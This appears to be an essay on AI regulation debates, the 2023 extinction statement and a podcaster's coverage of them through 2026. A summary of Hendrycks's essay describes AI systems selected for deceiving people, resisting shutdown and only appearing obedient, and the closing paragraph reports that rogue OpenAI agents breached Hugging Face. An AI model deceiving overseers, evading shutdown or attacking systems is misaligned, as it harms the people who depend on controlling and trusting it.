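While OpenAI was arguing for lighter rules, the accusation became close to official policy in Washington. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting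 startups.

Sacks was still making the case in August 2026, when he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a fair answer to the claim that rules would cripple AI, but a weaker one to the charge of capture, because an industry can thrive while a few large firms dominate it.

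### Licensing in practice in 2026

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in 2026 it began to act as though it had one. In June, President Trump signed an executive order allowing companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models a month before release. An earlier draft would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*.

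That same month the government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models. Kahn (2026) concluded in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the country now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and didn't want to admit it. The government had lifted the controls by early July, but Fortune (2026) judged that it was still operating "essentially a licensing regime".

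The White House also intervened over Mythos by making a request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no concrete thresholds for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

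This is only a partial test of the 2023 argument, since Altman had proposed an agency with published standards and a threshold to spare small developers. Still, the result runs against the critics' prediction. The controls hit Anthropic, a leading lab that Sacks had accused of seeking capture. Kahn reported that they delighted China's open-source developers, whose models compete with Anthropic's.

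The outcome could change if the government also restricts those competitors. Semafor reported that by late July Washington was considering curbs on Chinese open-source AI, and that technology leaders disagreed about whether they were needed. Such curbs could give American frontier labs the protection that critics accused OpenAI of wanting in 2023, though the stated reason would be China.

Whittemore took up this dispute in *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use*, a 2026 episode of The AI Daily Brief. He writes in his notes that the outcome could affect AI costs, competition and access to powerful models. He also refers to "the White House's increasingly murky approach to AI regulation". Both supporters and opponents of licensing could make that criticism of how the government was regulating.

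## The extinction statement and how Whittemore covered it

The Center for AI Safety published its statement two weeks after a Senate hearing at which extinction had barely come up. The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included the heads of three frontier labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They were two of the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition" and listed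 philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists alongside the AI researchers.

### Why it was one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". *Columbia Journalism Review* explained that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Every added clause would have led some of them not to sign.

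The center also wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wrote on the page for the *Statement on AI Risk* that people found this hard, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were concerned. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank, and a public list of respected names makes it easier to speak up. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

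The statement was brief, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signatories had not said what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. People who wanted licences could therefore sign it alongside people who only wanted more research.

### The March letter

An open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had been far more specific. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders urged AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly.

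Altman had criticised that letter, as Meyer (2023) noted when comparing the two in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. He complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also had a practical reason not to sign, since a pause would have applied to whatever OpenAI trained next. The May statement committed him to nothing, which made it a good way to count how many people took the danger seriously, but a lab leader's signature was little evidence of what his company would do.

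### Objections and replies

Many critics said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Popular Science listed discriminatory algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. He was right in principle, but legislators have limited time, and the critics worried about which problem would get it. The Senate hearing offers little support for that worry, since the senators had spent most of it on present harms.

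Other critics thought the statement was publicity, because a company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors and customers how powerful the product is. This may describe an effect of the statement, but it doesn't explain well why most people signed. Many of the signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak more freely about the dangers. Even Altman had voiced his fears in early 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, when he wrote the line about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal later read to him at the hearing.

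The charge of self-interest overlapped with the argument about regulatory capture, since alarm about extinction could help frontier labs get rules that suited them. However, the statement proposed no rules, and if fear of extinction had been obviously good for business, more of the large technology companies would probably have promoted it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, but Meta, which had a great deal to gain from AI, employed LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics.

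These replies work better for the academics than for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who were warning of a catastrophe while running the companies most likely to cause it. Even if they were sincere, they needed to show that the world was safer with them building advanced AI than without them, which a 22-word statement could not do.

### What Whittemore published that week

Whittemore had been following the subject closely. In his notes for a recap on 6 May, he argued that Hinton's departure from Google and success in bringing AI safety into the mainstream gave the week "huge, if subtle, significance". On 25 May he covered warnings about AI from Musk and Eric Schmidt. On 28 May, two days before the statement came out, he read an essay by Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, comparing the public's response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore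 an approaching comet.

It is therefore surprising that the statement appears in none of his titles or episode notes from 30 May to 2 June. His main subjects on those four days were:

- Nvidia's new chips and supercomputer
- whether people were overrating ChatGPT's plugins
- an OpenAI training method that might help with both mathematics and alignment
- a false story about an AI drone that killed its operator in an American military simulation

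The notes for 30 and 31 May are only a sentence or two long and do not list the smaller stories he covered, so he may well have discussed the statement on air. But there is no written record of what he thought it meant or why he believed people had signed it. The statement is also absent from the notes for the 4 June weekly recap.

An Air Force officer had described a drone simulation as if it had happened, then said it was a thought experiment. In his notes, Whittemore calls the story "bogus" and mentions that it had made headlines around the world. He was evidently willing to correct a frightening story about AI in the same week that experts were asking the public to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

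### Two arguments from *TIME*

On 3 June Whittemore devoted a weekend episode to *TIME* magazine's cover story, "The End of Humanity", and read two essays from the magazine. In his notes he called the cover "a marker of how much the AI risk and safety conversation has gone mainstream".

Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys of AI experts, argued in "AI Is Not an Arms Race" that people were using the wrong model of competition. In a classic arms race, each country is better off building weapons whatever its rival does, either to keep up or to gain an advantage. So both arm, though both would prefer that neither did.

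Grace objected that this depends on the winner being able to enjoy the victory. If nobody can control the AI that the winner builds, the winner loses along with everyone else. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but someone may sprint because he thinks he can do it more safely than a neighbour who might otherwise sprint first.

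Whether racing makes sense then depends on the numbers. Suppose a lab believes it would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it raced, while a careless rival would have a 30% chance. Racing looks like the safer choice if the rival is going to race anyway. But if the rival would slow down if the lab did, and both could then cut the risk to 5%, racing makes things much worse. Grace wanted people to examine such details, including how much safety they would gain by going slowly, before concluding that they had no choice. She also thought they had barely explored ways to coordinate.

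Hendrycks's essay, "The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI", described how people could lose control to AI without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He imagined a chief executive who gives an AI assistant simple tasks, such as drafting emails. It does them well, so she lets it run her inbox and then spend money. She checks its work less and less because checking is slow. Companies that keep tighter control of their AI fall behind, and eventually people run very little of the economy.

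Hendrycks saw this as natural selection, which occurs whenever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and have some characteristics that help them spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that perform badly. Selection would then favour traits that help a system gain influence, even if no developer wanted them. Those traits could include deceiving people or making itself hard to switch off.

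Breeders made dogs friendlier by choosing which ones to keep, but we can't rely on people to do the same with AI systems, because developers can't see the traits that matter. A system that only appears obedient will pass the same tests as one that is obedient, and a company under pressure from competitors may not check carefully.

The two essays conflict more than their place in the same episode suggests. Grace thought that racing might be against a developer's own interests, while in Hendrycks's story each step benefits the company that takes it. Her argument is strongest when the danger comes from one reckless project whose leaders would suffer the consequences. His applies when many companies each add a little to a shared risk, and prudence won't stop them without a rule or an agreement. Whittemore doesn't say in his notes which essay he found more convincing.

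### Andreessen, Patel and Eth

The following weekend Whittemore covered an opponent of the statement, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups. Andreessen had just published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of about 7,000 words, and Whittemore used a clone of his own voice to read all of it in a 43-minute episode on 11 June. He titled the episode "Will AI Save The World?" and added only, in his notes, that Andreessen claims it will.

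Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no more reason to kill anyone than a toaster has. He thought predictions of extinction were unscientific because nobody could say what would disprove them. He compared his opponents to the supporters of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers supported the ban because they could make money selling it illegally. He thought some of his opponents were sincere, like the Baptists, while others were chief executives who, like the bootleggers, would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors.

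This version of the self-interest objection is more careful because it allows that many of the signatories may have been honest. It also applies to Andreessen, who had money in companies that regulation might hurt. Neither side's motives can settle whether people would keep control of a system much more capable than they are.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, made much the same complaint in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", which Whittemore read on 17 June. Patel agreed with much of Andreessen's essay. He thought that people exaggerated the danger of misinformation, that regulation often does harm, and that it would be bad for China to overtake the United States. But he said that Andreessen had questioned the motives of people worried about alignment without addressing their concerns. Patel had the stronger argument. Describing AI as code does not show that it is safe, because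 developers train a language model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and what it learns can surprise them.

Whittemore gave each essay its own episode, so his audience heard the optimistic case in full before the criticism. That looks like an effort to be fair, though it could also mean that he found Andreessen's essay inadequate. He gave a clearer reason for choosing a text in his notes for another reading that month. On 25 June he read from the work of Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called for slowing "the race to God-like AI". The British government had just chosen Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce, and Whittemore wanted listeners to understand the perspective Hogarth was bringing to the job.

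On 5 August Whittemore read an essay by the researcher Daniel Eth on why people who worry about AI keep working on it, a question the heads of the labs had left open when they signed the statement. OpenAI had argued in its May proposal on superintelligence that the benefits were enormous and that stopping would be very hard, because building such systems was getting cheaper and more groups were trying. Grace's essay contains a counterargument, that stopping may look impossible partly because the people best placed to organise it have assumed that it is.

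### *Pacing the Frontier*

In 2025 more than 50,000 people endorsed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety described the letter as building on the 2023 statement and other letters.

In The AI Daily Brief's *AI Optimism vs AI Pessimism* (2026), a newsletter from 14 July, Whittemore criticized years of open letters and doomsday scenarios that "never quite connected with reality". He did not name the extinction statement, but it is one of the best-known letters of that period, so his criticism probably covers it. He preferred two recent efforts, a statement on AI's economic impact backed by Nobel laureates and a scenario for how the United States and China might coordinate a slowdown.

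Two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of frontier labs published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei signed again, and Fortune (2026) also named the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, as signatories.

The signatories asked Washington to support work with other countries on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to check. The technical tools might include a way to verify that a rival country has slowed down too.

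This 2026 letter supplies much of what the 2023 statement left out, including who should act and what they should do, but it is vaguer about the danger. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it but would have been more explicit about existential risk. He thought this restraint helped attract signatures, as did asking for groundwork instead of an immediate slowdown. Hendrycks, by contrast, had won broad support in 2023 by naming the danger and omitting the remedy. The letter's organisers still put off the hardest decision, which is when anyone should use the tools they want developed.

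Whittemore covered the letter the next day in "The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down", and this time his opinion is on record, in the accompanying newsletter of the same title (The AI Daily Brief, 2026). He listed the main criticisms: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. "All of that criticism has merit," he wrote, adding that the letter had the same communications problems that had troubled the industry for years. He still saw the fight over the letter as a reason for optimism.

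Whittemore was more willing to credit the charge of regulatory capture here than in June 2023, when he had dismissed the outrage over OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. He thought the criticism had merit, but he did not say in the newsletter that the signatories were insincere. The complaint that the labs could simply stop is weaker than it sounds, because a lab that stops alone may only lose its lead to the others. That is why the signatories wanted an international effort.

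Whittemore had looked at the other side's interests the day before, in an episode on a letter from large technology companies defending open models. Anthropic had not signed the companies' letter, and in his notes Whittemore promised to explain "what each side stands to gain". He also considered explanations besides commercial interest for *Pacing the Frontier*. According to a summary of that episode from The AI Daily Brief, he discussed the security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which many people saw as the catalyst for *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's rogue agents had carried out the attack, so employees of the labs had a recent reason to fear what they were building.
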